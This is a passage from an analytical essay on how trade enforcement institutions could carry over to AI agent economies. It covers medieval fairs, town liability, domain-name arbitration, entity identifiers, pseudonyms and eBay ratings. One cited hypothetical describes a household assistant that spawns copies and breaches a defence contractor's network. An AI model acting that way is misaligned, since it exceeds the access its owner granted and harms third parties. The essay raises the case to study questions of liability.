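This protection works only if α is at most Q + (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ), a simpler way of writing the paper's condition. In the hardest case the limit is 0.33 + 6.03 = 6.36, but α is 7, so the protection fails. The trader would do better to pay a small bribe, cheat his next partner and leave the market for good. Raising δ to about 0.91 would restore the protection.

It is harder to stop a guilty trader from paying the judge to hide an unpaid judgment, because both profit. Milgrom and colleagues think this is probably the most difficult kind of corruption to deter, and they don't solve it. In an agent economy, a company that runs a marketplace and also judges its disputes would have a reason to go easy on its largest sellers, even without a bribe.

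### Who judged disputes at the Champagne fairs

Milgrom and colleagues say that the fairs inspired their model, and that medieval merchants developed their own law and used it without the help of a state. Their article isn't entirely consistent about this, because they also say that the fairs controlled who could enter and that a merchant caught cheating there would go to jail, so payment wasn't simply voluntary.

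Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, entirely reject the view that the fairs relied on private courts. Six fairs a year, each lasting about six weeks, rotated among four towns. The counts of Champagne, who governed the area almost independently of France, had four levels of courts, and foreign merchants could bring cases at most of them. The counts also appointed fair-wardens, whose powers grew over about a century.

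| Date | What the records show |
|---|---|
| 1174 | First mention of the fair-wardens, who had to announce a rule on weights and measures |
| 1225 | First known case of the wardens witnessing a merchant's contract, under their personal seals |
| 1247 | The wardens use an official seal of the fair |
| 1260s | The wardens can confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people |
| 1270s | The wardens claim a duty to enforce the fairs' contracts everywhere |

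Merchants could also choose other courts. A priory in Provins controlled justice in the town for the first week of the autumn fair, under a charter of 1153. Its court had low fees and a reputation for speed, and was so popular that it usually sat until midnight on its last day. Town courts competed for merchants' cases too, because court fees were the towns' only regular income. Edwards and Ogilvie think this competition encouraged the courts to be fair to foreigners.

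The counts had good reason to look after visiting merchants, since the fairs earned them a lot of money. When a French nobleman robbed some moneychangers on their way to Provins in 1148, Count Thibault II demanded compensation from the regent of France, writing that such attacks led to "nothing less than the ruin of my fairs".

This evidence seriously weakens the claim that commercial law grew without rulers, because the fairs are its most famous example. It weakens the model less, because Theorem 3 does not require the judge to be a private person, and a count's officer could keep a record of unpaid judgments just as well. Edwards and Ogilvie accept that reputation probably played some part, but they deny that there were private judges and that reputation was enough by itself.

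Reputation mattered most when a debtor had gone home. The wardens couldn't arrest a man in Florence, so they wrote to the authorities there and asked them to make him pay. After at least three letters, they could threaten to ban all merchants under those authorities from the fairs. In 1299–1300, for example, they wanted the mayor of London to arrest a Florentine over a debt of 1,600 livres. The mayor heard the man's side and decided that he owed nothing. The wardens then threatened to ban the merchants of London, not those of Florence, because London's court had refused to help.

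Threats like this often failed. In another case London stalled the wardens for seven years, Florence once replied that it was too busy, and merchants from Cahors came to the fairs in 1264 despite a ban. Still, creditors kept paying the wardens to write these letters, so they must have expected some of them to work. But the bans can't explain the fairs' success, because the fairs were Europe's leading market from about 1180, and Edwards and Ogilvie find no ban before 1260 that enforced an ordinary merchant's contract.

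The wardens' court took at least half a century to develop, from 1174 to the 1220s, when it sat throughout every fair. Merchants came to prefer it in 1274, according to Kadens in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, so by that measure it took a full century. Identifiable rulers made each change, but nobody seems to have planned the court as a whole. It evolved even though it was public, so its history is poor evidence that trade can work without the state, but fairly good evidence that courts can take a long time to develop.

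A ruler could also undo the work quickly. The French crown took over Champagne in 1285, and in January 1297 its officials arrested all the Flemish merchants at the Lagny fair and sold their goods. Tax revenue from the other five fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–9. Kadens, following older research, thinks the fairs declined as markets for goods before the 1270s, but a later date is more convincing because revenue was higher in 1296 than in any earlier year on record. Traders take a similar risk when they rely on courts controlled by one powerful owner, such as a king or a software company.

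### The law that merchants supposedly shared

Bruce Benson and others make the broader claim that merchants all over medieval Europe followed one body of commercial law that they had created themselves. Dyble (2025), in *The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis*, breaks this into three parts: the law was the same everywhere, was independent of other legal systems, and came from custom. People have argued about the claim for at least 120 years. Dyble says historians working in the archives have found virtually no evidence of a universal customary law.

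Kadens explains why they were unlikely to have found any. Long-distance merchants were a small minority at the fairs. Ypres was one of the most important Flemish towns sending merchants to Champagne, but when all its merchants who traded there put their names to a document in 1277, there were eleven of them. Most people at a fair were local, and they had no reason to give up their own law for one that suited foreigners. The lord who owned a fair also set many of its rules, including opening hours, weights and some prices.

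Even maritime law, supposedly the best example of a shared custom, differed in its details. Under most sea codes, the owner of goods on a wrecked ship owed freight only on the goods that were saved. But one rule in Lübeck set this at half the normal freight, and another at the full amount. In 1428–9 a court in Danzig decided that half was due if the ship sank within sight of the harbour and the full amount if it sank further out. In 1486 it awarded half for a ship wrecked near Danzig, hundreds of miles from its home port of Riga.

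The phrase "law merchant" appears in medieval documents only in England, and only from the late thirteenth century. It mostly referred to procedure, such as quicker hearings. According to Kadens, the idea of a universal merchant law came largely from seventeenth-century English writers who were taking sides in a dispute over which courts should hear commercial cases.

Custom leaves fewer traces than legislation, so missing evidence wouldn't normally prove much. It counts for more here because if courts across Europe had applied the same rules for four or five hundred years, some of their records should show it. Instead, the records show local courts applying local law.

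Private courts existed on a smaller scale. Merchant guilds in Flemish towns told their members at English fairs to stay out of the English courts and take their disputes with one another to a judge they had elected. But each guild followed its own town's rules, which is almost the opposite of a universal law. Kadens (2004) argued that merchants' customs worked within a framework of police power and might have failed to regulate trade without it.

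The evolutionary account is partly right. Dyble accepts that merchants' practices gradually supplied new legal principles, and objects only to treating this long process as a legal system that was complete at some particular date. Agents' customs could contribute to law in the same way. But merchants probably never produced a complete commercial code by themselves, so they are a poor precedent for expecting agents to do so.

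Masten and Prüfer (2014) use a model in *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions* to show that communities and courts tend to support different types of deals, but that having courts weakens enforcement by the community. One likely reason is that exclusion hurts cheats less when they can still find partners who rely on the courts. So adding a court to a market where traders already police each other may do some harm as well as good.

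### A dispute system built in nineteen months

In the late 1990s, cybersquatters registered internet addresses that contained other companies' trademarks, hoping to sell the addresses to those companies or profit from the confusion. The trademark owner and the person who held the address might be in different countries and have no previous dealings, so they could be at least as distant from each other as two merchants at a fair.

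ICANN's *Timeline for the Formulation and Implementation of the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy* shows how fast the remedy came: about nineteen months passed between a US government paper and the first decision. ICANN is the non-profit corporation that coordinates internet names. In the paper, published in June 1998, the government called for such a body and said it would ask the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, to study the trademark problem. WIPO consulted for nearly ten months and reported in April 1999. ICANN's board adopted a policy on August 26 and approved the detailed rules on October 24. The first case, over worldwrestlingfederation.com, began on December 9 and ended on January 14, 2000, when the panel ordered the holder to transfer the name.

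ICANN's *List of Proceedings Under Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy* shows that a WIPO case begun on November 29, 2000 was number 1539 for that year, so the system was clearly in routine use by then. Measured to routine use rather than to the first decision, the total is two and a half years. A fair count would be somewhat longer, because it has to include the earlier dispute policy of Network Solutions, a large seller of domain names. Even so, the system developed far faster than the wardens of Champagne did.

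The drafters built on earlier work. WIPO (1999) described the policy as essentially adopting the recommendations in its April report, and ICANN's staff also had a model policy written by a group of registrars, the companies that sell domain names. ICANN's *Second Staff Report on Implementation Documents for the Uniform Dispute Resolution Policy* (1999) describes the last stage. A committee of five advised the staff, and the public had two weeks to comment on the draft and sent about 90 comments. Trademark owners wanted the policy to cover more disputes, and non-commercial groups wanted it to cover fewer. The staff put both requests aside for later study, arguing that experience would be a better guide.

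They could do this because the policy applies only to people who register a name in bad faith to profit from somebody else's trademark. If both sides have a genuine claim to the name, the case goes to the ordinary courts, and the registrar leaves the registration unchanged until they decide. The staff report calls this narrow scope "a feature of the policy, not a flaw". The panels therefore get the easy cases, and they can rely on trademark law that courts had already developed over a long time.

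Enforcement is easy as well. ICANN's *Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy* (1999) is part of the contract that everyone signs when registering a name. If the holder loses, the registrar transfers or cancels the name. The loser doesn't have to cooperate, so most of Theorem 3 becomes irrelevant. Nobody has to choose a J that the loser would be willing to pay, and it doesn't matter whether the loser ever registers another name. The wardens of Champagne had no such control over a debtor's goods in Florence. A loser who thinks the panel got it wrong can still go to court.

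The system has lasted, and WIPO says it has resolved more than 80,000 domain-name cases in 25 years. It received a record 6,282 cases in 2025, only slightly more than the 6,168 of the year before, according to Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026). These totals include cases under similar policies for country addresses such as .mx. Other providers together issued about 44 percent of 2025 decisions, according to GigaLaw's *Domain Name Disputes Rise and Fall in 2025*.

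It is less clear whether the system is fair. GigaLaw's *Domain Dispute Digest* (2025) counts 3,015 outcomes in the second quarter of 2025, of which 2,840 were transfers to the complainant and 153 were denials. The 94 percent transfer rate doesn't prove bias, because a policy that covers only blatant cases should produce lopsided results. But the complainant chooses which provider hears the case, so a provider that wants more cases has a reason to please complainants. The rules reduce this problem by giving both sides a say in who sits on the panel. Milgrom and colleagues' judge has less reason to favor one side, because the fee comes from both traders.

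Revising the policy has taken much longer than writing it. In 1999, ICANN's staff wanted to take proposed refinements to the board the following year. In January 2026, WIPO was still awaiting a "long-anticipated" ICANN review.

### Disputes between AI agents

Most disputes over what agents buy don't need a new kind of court yet, because the buyer can ask the shop for a refund, request a chargeback from the card company or, if the sum is large enough, sue. None of this works well for two agents that make many tiny deals with each other across borders. Almendares suggests that a reputation system like the law merchant's could help where lawsuits cost too much. He thinks arbitration, in which the parties agree to let a private judge decide, has only some of the right features and tends to serve specialised fields.

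People already use AI to write filings in disputes. In a domain-name case that WIPO lists among the notable ones of 2025, the panel said it would scrutinize AI-generated complaints and responses more closely. It warned that AI tools can't replace professional advice, and that an AI-written response would inspire little confidence unless someone had checked it thoroughly. The panel was concerned with people using AI to argue their cases, which is very different from agents bringing their own.

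Something like the domain-name policy could probably be ready for agents within a few years. A marketplace could require every company that runs an agent to accept the rules by contract and leave a deposit. An arbitrator could then pay victims from the deposit without waiting for the loser to agree. To be quick, the system would have to stick to breaches that are easy to verify, such as a payment that never arrived or a file that the seller never sent. Judging whether research or a design was good enough would be much harder, and there isn't yet a body of settled law about agents to help.

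An AI arbitrator could make appeals very cheap, which would help with small orders. But it would make mistakes, and Theorem 3 assumes a judge who never does. Suppose the award is 3, as in the hardest case, and the arbitrator wrongly accepts one false claim in twenty. A false claim then brings in 0.15 on average. If filing a claim cost 3, false claims would lose money, but at a cost of 0.1, an agent could profit by automatically accusing every honest partner. The marketplace could prevent this by taking a deposit of 0.2 with each claim and keeping it if the arbitrator rejects the claim. False claims would then lose money on average, while claimants with a good case would nearly always get their deposit back.

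## Identity and responsibility for broken promises

A record of unpaid judgments is of little use if a cheat can come back under another name. The judge in Milgrom and colleagues' model always knows each trader's identity. Real medieval courts had no photographs or passports, forged documents were common, and most ordinary people had no surname. But a merchant could usually prove which town he came from, so courts held the whole town responsible for his obligations.

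### When a town paid for its merchants

*The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis*, part of Greif's 2006 book on medieval trade, describes what he calls the community responsibility system. If a merchant from Pisa borrowed money in Florence and went home without repaying it, the lender could complain to a Florentine court, which would ask Pisa for compensation. If Pisa refused, the court could seize the goods of any Pisan in Florence, including people who had never met the debtor. In 1238 a woman named Beatrice asked the court to seize Pisans' goods over money she said the heirs of Ubaldo Viscount owed her. Pisa refused to pay, and the court granted her request.

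Town courts mostly served the local elite. Greif argues that this bias made them fair to outsiders, as long as the town stood to lose enough trade. Suppose the debt with interest is 110, the lender spends 5 on complaining, and his court spends 5 on investigating. In Greif's model, the court demands all 120 from the debtor's town. That town spends another 5 on checking the claim, so settling costs it 125. If it refuses, its merchants lose their goods in the lender's town and all future trade there. It therefore pays if these are worth at least 125. It then fines the debtor 125 to get its money back, so he would have done better to repay the 110.

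The lender's court could also cheat by seizing all the goods within its reach on a false claim. It refrains from this only if continued lending is worth more to its own people than those goods are.

The system could deter a merchant from cheating even on his last trip before retirement, when he had no future business to lose, because his town would still be trading and could fine him. Lenders needed to know only a borrower's name and town, not his past. Merchants from the same town travelled and lodged together, witnessed one another's contracts and often spoke a recognisable dialect, so lying about one's identity was risky.

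The system harmed people who had nothing to do with the debts, and students in Bologna were asking for protection from seizure as early as 1155. Courts could also disagree in good faith about whether a debt was still owed. Some costly disputes were unavoidable, because a town that always paid would invite false claims and one that never paid would encourage its merchants to default. Between 1280 and 1298 Florence had 36 known cases of dispute, seizure or suspended trade, involving as many as 25 cities. The system also seems to have covered only promises that a court could easily check, such as debts. Greif finds no sign that it governed agents with wide discretion, like those the Maghribi traders used.

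Nobody knows who started the system. King Henry I gave Londoners a right of this kind in the early 1130s, and by 1256 the charters of towns with 65 percent of England's urban population regulated such seizures. So did 33 of Florence's 44 surviving commercial treaties from before 1300. The system therefore took up to about 125 years to go from its first English record to routine use, or longer if it began before anyone wrote it down. Some of the spread was deliberate copying, since the charters of 35 English towns refer to Lincoln's earlier one.

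Greif also counted the Champagne fairs as an example, writing that the authorities there gave up their legal rights over visiting merchants and left each man to the law of his own community. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012) show that this is wrong. Foreign merchants had no consuls at the fairs until the 1240s, about sixty years after they began to come in large numbers. Only the Italians and Provençals ever had consuls with legal powers, and those consuls could settle disputes only within their own group. The counts also promised visitors freedom from all reprisals except those that the fair-wardens ordered. In 1294, when a fair official asked the merchant guild of Siena to prosecute one of its townsmen, the guild sent him to the town's chief magistrate because the magistrate had more power.

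This removes the most famous example, but the English charters and Florentine treaties remain as evidence. Whether reprisals were "communal" or "public" also matters less than it first appears, because the towns in Greif's account had courts that could lawfully seize goods. His system was already a form of public enforcement.

### Why it stopped working

The system depended on people knowing who belonged to which town, and trade made towns too large for that. A man who lived just outside a growing English town could pass himself off as one of its merchants, borrow money, and go home to a village where the town's courts had no power.

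A case at the St Ives fair in 1275 shows how confusing this became. Creditors tried to make merchants from Leicester pay Thomas Coventry's debt, and the merchants replied that he had never belonged to their community. Coventry then turned up, said that he did come from Leicester, and sued the creditors for the harm their accusation had done him. The creditors answered that, as Londoners, they were exempt from the court's authority.

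Creditors began to look for other ways to recover debts. English merchants could pay to register a debt with the royal chancery, which let them claim the debtor's own property. The surviving rolls contain one such entry for 1257, four for 1269 and 43 for 1271. In Italy, defaulters were fleeing their home towns, and between 1254 and 1298 Florence signed at least twelve treaties that let other cities detain them.

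Rich merchants turned against the system too. They could borrow on their own reputations, and they had the most goods abroad for a foreign court to seize. In 1279, after such merchants had gained control of Florence, the city agreed with Venice, Genoa and most of the towns of Tuscany and Lombardy to abolish the system. Greif concludes that the system undermined itself by encouraging the trade and urban growth that made it unworkable. That is plausible, although his evidence on motives is thin.

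England abolished collective liability for debt by statute in 1275, but replacing it took much longer. According to a statute of 1283, merchants were becoming poor because there was no speedy law for recovering their money. In 1286 towns were still receiving charters that allowed collective seizures, and about a third of the London mayor's surviving letters on economic matters from 1360–70 still reflect the old system. In Germany, which had no strong central ruler, merchants hired lords with private armies to collect from whole towns, and Frankfurt was involved in at least 229 such feuds between 1380 and 1433.

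### The registered company

A town's merchants were liable for debts they had never agreed to, whereas limited liability protects people who chose to invest in a business from having to pay its debts. The company owes the money, and its owners can normally lose only what they invested. Creditors accept this if they can tell which company they are dealing with and know that they can't take the owners' houses.

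Britain reached this arrangement slowly. The East India Company got its royal charter in 1600, but charters were privileges granted to a few large ventures. Most other businesses were partnerships, whose members were liable for all the business's debts. The Bubble Act of 1720 restricted companies without a charter, so lawyers used trust deeds to create substitutes. In 1844 Parliament required large businesses with transferable shares to enter their details on a new public register. It added limited liability in 1855, on condition that the company put the word "limited" in its name as a warning. From 1856 any seven people could form such a company.

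Even then the courts had to decide how far the separation went. Aron Salomon, a London bootmaker, sold his business to a company in which he held nearly all the shares and his family held the rest. When it failed, the liquidator tried to make Salomon pay its debts. In 1896 the House of Lords ruled that he didn't have to, because the company was a separate person in law. The ruling came 52 years after the register was created and nearly three centuries after the first great chartered companies. Parliament wrote the main rules, but only after generations of merchants and lawyers had shown what businesses wanted.

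A register identifies the company, but not always its owners. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib point out in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that many US states let people form a limited liability company without disclosing who owns it. A federal rule that would have required companies to report their owners' names now exempts those created in the United States.

### A number for every firm in finance

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, regulators and other banks struggled to work out how much they had at risk with its many subsidiaries. Each institution had its own names and codes for the same firms. The official remedy is the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that belongs to one legal entity and leads to a free public record of its name, address and, in many cases, its parent company.

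The G20 governments backed the LEI in November 2011, and the international standard and the first codes followed in 2012. A foundation to run the system opened in 2014. By the start of 2018 about a million entities had a code, and the total later passed two million. The LEI took a little over seven years to go from the first official US proposal in 2010 to routine use in European securities markets in 2018. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-information company, had been numbering businesses since the 1960s, so the time from the first attempt at business identifiers would be several times longer.

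Firms adopted the LEI mainly because regulators made them. US rules on derivatives created the first large demand. Then European rules barred investment firms, from January 2018, from trading for corporate clients without an LEI, and the number of codes roughly doubled in the year before the ban. Many owners let their codes lapse once no rule requires them to pay the yearly renewal fee. Only a tiny share of the world's businesses have an LEI even now, because a business that never trades securities, such as a bakery, has no reason to get one.

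The designers of the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) could move quickly because the hardest part, deciding what counts as a company, was already done. Official business registers had been doing it for a century and a half, and the organisations that issue LEIs check applicants against them. An LEI identifies which firm owes a creditor money, but it doesn't settle who pays if the owner lets that firm fail and forms another.

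### The price of a new name

Online, someone can start again under a new name with a few keystrokes. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) analyze how this affects cooperation. In their game, players meet at random, and each round newcomers replace a fixed share of them. The payoffs are those of the earlier trading game with α = 2 and β = 1.

If nobody can change names, everyone can cooperate. Players trust newcomers and punish a cheat in the next round. This works as long as no more than half the players leave in each round. (Theorem 1 gives the same threshold for these payoffs if δ is replaced by the probability that a player stays.) If players can change names at will, this strategy fails because a cheat can return as a newcomer and be trusted again.

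In theory, players could prevent cheating by agreeing that everybody will cheat for ever once anyone cheats. But one malicious player, or one honest player who hits the wrong key, would then destroy the market. Friedman and Resnick prove that if there is even a small lasting chance of such events, no stable pattern of behaviour does much better than distrusting all newcomers, who must accept bad treatment until they have a good record.

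This deters players from cheating and then taking a new name. If an established player cheats a newcomer who deals honestly, the newcomer gets −1 instead of 1. A player who takes a new name therefore loses 2, while he gains only 1 by cheating. But the pair together earn 1 instead of 2, and every newcomer goes through this, including those who have never cheated. Friedman and Resnick give the example of an online group of about 400 parents of premature babies. After a girl deceived them, they began to verify that members really were such parents, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

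An entry fee avoids the waste because somebody receives the money, but it keeps out people who would gain only a little from joining. Friedman and Resnick prefer a free identifier that nobody can replace. An issuer checks each person's identity and gives them exactly one identifier for each marketplace or forum, using encryption to keep it separate from their real name. People stay anonymous, but they can't escape a bad record by getting a new identifier.

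The same problem affects the law merchant. Milgrom and colleagues don't include name changes, so the following extension is original and not part of their theory. Let E be the cost of getting a clean new identity, measured like everything else in rounds of honest profit. The extension makes these assumptions:

- Other traders can't tell a cheat with a new name from an honest newcomer.
- The cheat pays E as soon as he drops the old name, and never gets it back.
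- He can cheat only one partner before the judge records it.
- Honest newcomers pay E too.
- No court can seize anything from him.

A cheat who ignores a judgment can now leave the market for good, or pay E and carry on. He will therefore never pay a judgment that costs him more than E. But by Theorem 3 the judgment has to cost him at least α − 1, or cheating pays, and at least f(C), or victims don't bother to appeal. So E has to be at least as large as both. It also can't be more than an honest newcomer expects to earn, or he won't join. Together, these conditions give

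max[α − 1, f(C)] ≤ E ≤ (1 − Q)/(1 − δ).

With α = 7, a new identity has to cost at least six rounds of honest profit to stop cheats from returning. In the hardest case from the previous section (Q = 0.33, δ = 0.9), an honest newcomer can expect to earn 6.7, so a higher fee would keep honest traders out. E therefore has to be between 6 and 6.7.

Faster trade helps only with the upper limit. If traders make ten deals in the time they used to make one, an honest newcomer can expect to earn about 64 and can easily afford a fee of 6. The lower limit doesn't depend on δ, because an agent that can get a new name for free loses nothing by cheating, however often it trades.

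A refundable deposit is better than a fee because a cheat forfeits it, while an honest trader gets it back on leaving and loses only the use of the money in the meantime. The deposit also has to grow with the number of open deals. If an agent can cheat ten partners before the cheating appears on its record, E has to be 60.

### Copies, mergers and deletions

Friedman and Resnick's best remedy depends on an issuer who can count people, and AI agents are much harder to count. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection. The copies consult another company's model and hire some cheaper ones, and three months later the owner learns that one of them broke into a defence contractor's network. By then the cheap models no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

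They compare the problem to punishing one identical twin for what the other did. If the twins care only about themselves, fining Anna doesn't deter Betty. If each is happy as long as either succeeds, Anna may confess to Betty's crimes or hand her money to Betty before the court can take it. A court would have to treat them as two people in the first situation and as one in the second, but with software it often can't tell which applies.

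*Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) shows that the technical facts can't settle the matter. In its simulation, 16 agents that plan routes, and 16 exact copies of their planning skill, carry out 64 prepaid tasks for eight customers. Only four tasks can run at once. Gurney and Morstatter ran the simulation under three sets of rules.

| How the rules treat a copy | Participants | Who owes the work | Who gets paid |
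|---|---|---|---|
| As a new, independent supplier | 40 | the copy | the copy |
| As a skill that the original licenses out | 24, plus 64 temporary workers without accounts | the temporary worker | the original |
| As a successor of the original | 40 | the original and its successors jointly | whichever of them did the work |

The routes, completion times and results were identical in all three runs. So even a complete log of what the software did doesn't show who owes what to whom, and somebody has to decide that in advance.

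The simulation doesn't test which rule is best. Every task succeeded, so it never mattered who was liable for a failure. The original agents all began with empty accounts, so it made no difference that successors don't inherit money. Gurney and Morstatter say their results have no bearing on efficiency, incentives or realism. An obvious next experiment would be to make some agents fail on purpose and see which rule lets them escape the consequences.

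The condition on E suggests that a copy should inherit its original's obligations. If a copy counts as a new supplier with a clean record, E is only the cost of making the copy, which is close to zero, and a cheat can escape its obligations by copying itself. Copies that trade under one name cause a different problem, because a thousand of them could cheat a thousand partners at once and lose only that name.

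Company law sensibly makes a merged company take on the debts of both original companies. Without a similar rule for agents, an agent could escape a bad record by merging with one that has a clean record. When an agent is deleted, as when a medieval merchant died, a debt can be recovered only if someone else is liable for it or if there is money held where the agent couldn't take it.

### Three ways to make someone answer

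The simplest proposal is to tie every agent to a person or company. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call this identity binding and compare it to a licence plate. A service checks who someone is and then links that identity to the agent or to what it does. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it only when there is a legal claim, much as internet providers identify customers for a criminal investigation.

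Binding an agent to its owner makes the agent's name as hard to replace as the owner's. But the owner may be abroad or have no money. If the owner is a company, E falls to the price of forming another one. In Wyoming, the filing fee for a limited liability company is about $100. If an honest deal earns $5 and α = 7, cheating brings in an extra $30, so cheating four victims covers the fee for a new company.

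Registering the agents themselves would add detail. Chan and colleagues suggest giving each running instance of an agent an identifier, with certificates that state, for example, which tools it can use and how much it can do without approval. A single record for each model would be too crude, because two instances of the same model can have different users and behave very differently. But as Chan and colleagues point out, an identifier is useful only if other parties recognise it.

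Arbel and colleagues go furthest, proposing to let AI agents manage companies called "A-corps". People would own each A-corp, and the public register would name its owners. The company could hold property, sign contracts and be taken to court. Any agent with the company's secret digital key could act for it and give other agents narrower permissions, such as spending up to $100. The law would treat anything done with a valid key or permission as the company's own act, so a court would never have to decide how many agents were involved.

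They expect the market to weed out unreliable agents under these rules. An agent needs money and computing power to achieve anything, so the agent that holds a company's key has good reason not to share it with others that might waste the company's assets or get it sued. Companies that choose badly run out of money and disappear. Human firms work roughly like this, but when they go bankrupt, their creditors bear the loss from unpaid debts. An agent whose company is nearly broke also has almost nothing to lose by cheating.

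| Proposal | Who compensates the victim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tie each agent to a person or company | that person or company | the owner may be a shell company or have no money |
| Register each agent | whoever the register names | it works only where others check the register |
| Let agents run companies | the company, up to what it owns | the company may own very little |

The proposals fit together fairly well. An A-corp needs a register and a named owner, and each proposal would benefit from a minimum deposit. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for owners, partly to encourage people to use the system, but would accept stricter liability if experience showed it was needed. Their best argument for making the agent's own assets liable is that owners often can't foresee or prevent what an agent does, a difficulty Hadfield and Koh also recognise. Without a minimum deposit,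 though, limited liability would make E far too small for large deals.

A marketplace could also revive part of the medieval system by holding an AI company responsible for every agent on its service. If Meta failed to compensate the victims of one agent, the marketplace could shut out all of Meta's agents. The company would have a strong reason to judge complaints fairly, as the medieval towns did. It could also identify its agents much better than a town could identify its members, because it runs the agents' software. But a ban would punish honest customers for what other people's agents did, and a marketplace that gets half its agent orders from one company might be afraid to impose it.

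### What exists in late 2026

Most shopping agents rely on their users' identities. The user has logged in and supplied a card, so the shop and the bank can trace an order to a person. In 2025 Chan and colleagues found nothing comparable for two agents that deal directly with each other, and many online accounts lead only to a pseudonym.

The law has changed less than the software. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that some robots might become "electronic persons", but this never became law. Wyoming and Tennessee recognise organisations that make decisions through software, so a company run by AI agents would have some precedent there. Arbel and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the public register their plan needs did not yet exist, and no country appears to have opened one since.

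Such a register needs only ordinary technology. Web browsers already verify websites' identities billions of times a day, using certificates that lead back to a trusted authority. Getting people to use a register is harder, and Arbel and colleagues doubt that they would do so voluntarily. Someone hit by an agent's car had no chance to check the agent's credentials, and some buyers prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. Arbel and colleagues would therefore require agents to show credentials and businesses to check them, and would penalize either for failing to do so. The European rule that made the LEI routine similarly put the duty to check on investment firms.

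## Rating systems built by online marketplaces

Pierre Omidyar opened an auction site, later called eBay, on Labor Day 1995 and ran it alone in his spare time. Buyers usually paid first and then waited for the parcel, so sellers had an obvious chance to cheat. Members traded under made-up names, and eBay checked little more than whether a buyer's email address worked.

Omidyar was soon settling members' quarrels. EcommerceBytes' *Why Pierre Omidyar Launched the eBay Feedback System* quotes him as later saying that he felt like a parent whose sons were hitting each other. On February 26, 1996, he announced a Feedback Forum where members could publicly praise or criticise one another, in a letter that eBay has since republished. The site had held nearly 10,000 auctions by then, and he had received only a few dozen complaints.

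An eBay rating was +1, 0 or −1, with one line of text. A member's score was the number of different people who had left a positive rating minus the number who had left a negative one. At first anyone could rate anyone, even without having traded with them. eBay required a transaction for negative ratings from February 1999, and for all ratings a year later.

According to the Academy of Achievement, eBay grew from 250,000 auctions in all of 1996 to 2 million in January 1997 alone. Data from 1999 provide better evidence that strangers were using the ratings. *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions* (Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2002) used eBay's records to follow 1,000 sellers through 168,680 sales over five months, and 89 percent of the buyer-seller pairs traded only once. In a separate sample of 36,233 items sold, buyers left a rating 51.7 percent of the time, though they gained nothing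 by it. So the rating system was in routine use within three years of its launch, and probably sooner.

### What the ratings told buyers

In that sample, 99.1 percent of buyers' ratings were positive and 0.6 percent were negative. The most common complaint in the negative ratings was that the buyer had paid but received nothing.

Even such a rosy record turned out to be useful. Resnick and Zeckhauser estimated the chance p that a buyer would leave a neutral or negative rating, given the seller's earlier ratings:

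ln[p/(1 − p)] = −3.94 + 0.77 ln(problems + 1) − 0.51 ln(positives + 1)

Here "problems" is the number of neutral and negative ratings the seller already had.

| Seller's record | Score on eBay | Estimated chance of a reported problem |
|---|---|---|
| No ratings | 0 | 1.91 percent |
| 100 positive | 100 | 0.18 percent |
| 100 positive, 3 negative | 97 | 0.53 percent |

A buyer who used this formula to skip about half the items could have avoided more than four-fifths of the purchases that led to a reported problem. But the score eBay displayed was a poor summary of a seller's record. Scores of 100 and 97 looked almost the same, although a seller with a 97 was about three times as likely to cause a problem. To find the complaints about a seller, a buyer had to scroll through all the praise.

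### What a good name was worth

Sellers with high scores often charge more, but they may also write better descriptions or have better goods. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, separated these effects with the help of John Swanson, a vintage postcard dealer with a score above 2,000 and one negative rating. Swanson made up pairs of similar lots. He sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his usual name and the other under one of seven new names, with the same terms and service. Each new name had its own page design, and the two lots in a pair went on sale two weeks apart, so that buyers wouldn't notice the experiment.

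The established name did better in 81 of the 198 pairs of lots and the new names in 58. The rest were ties, mostly because neither lot sold. Swanson sold 63 percent of the lots under his usual name and 56 percent under the new ones. Resnick and colleagues estimate that buyers would pay 8.1 percent more to the established seller, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from just below zero to almost 19 percent. An established name was probably worth something, but how much is uncertain.

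They also bought items from three of the new sellers to leave them one or two negative ratings. In 35 more pairs, these ratings had no detectable effect on what buyers would pay. That was surprising, because buyers had good reason to care about them. In the 1999 data, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and a clean record had reported problems in 0.71 percent of sales, compared with 2.50 percent for similar sellers with one earlier neutral or negative rating. Many buyers may have looked only at the score. A test with 35 pairs could also easily miss a modest effect.

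The 8.1 percent premium is large compared with the reported risk. If buyers cared only about the average outcome, a premium that size would make sense if newcomers were about 7.5 percentage points more likely to take the money and send nothing. The gap in reported problems was less than 2 points. Buyers may have been overcautious, or they may have guessed that many bad deals never appeared in the ratings.

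### Retaliation and silence

Buyers had a good reason to keep quiet because the seller could rate them back. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, studied 700,000 eBay transactions from 2006 and 2007 while advising the company on a redesign. When both sides left a negative, neutral or later withdrawn rating, the seller had rated second more than 85 percent of the time. Sellers typically answered a negative rating with another within a day, but took three days to give a negative rating after receiving a positive one.

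A lost parcel can annoy both the buyer and the seller, so matching complaints don't prove retaliation. But the correlation between their ratings was 0.88 when the seller rated second and only 0.35 when the buyer did, where 1 means that the two ratings always agree. If both were reporting the same bad deal, the order shouldn't matter so much.

Retaliation hurt buyers because about 65 percent of traders had both bought and sold, and eBay combined the ratings from both roles into one score. A 2004 rule that let the two sides agree to withdraw their ratings seems to have made the problem worse, because a seller could retaliate and then offer to withdraw that rating if the buyer withdrew the complaint.

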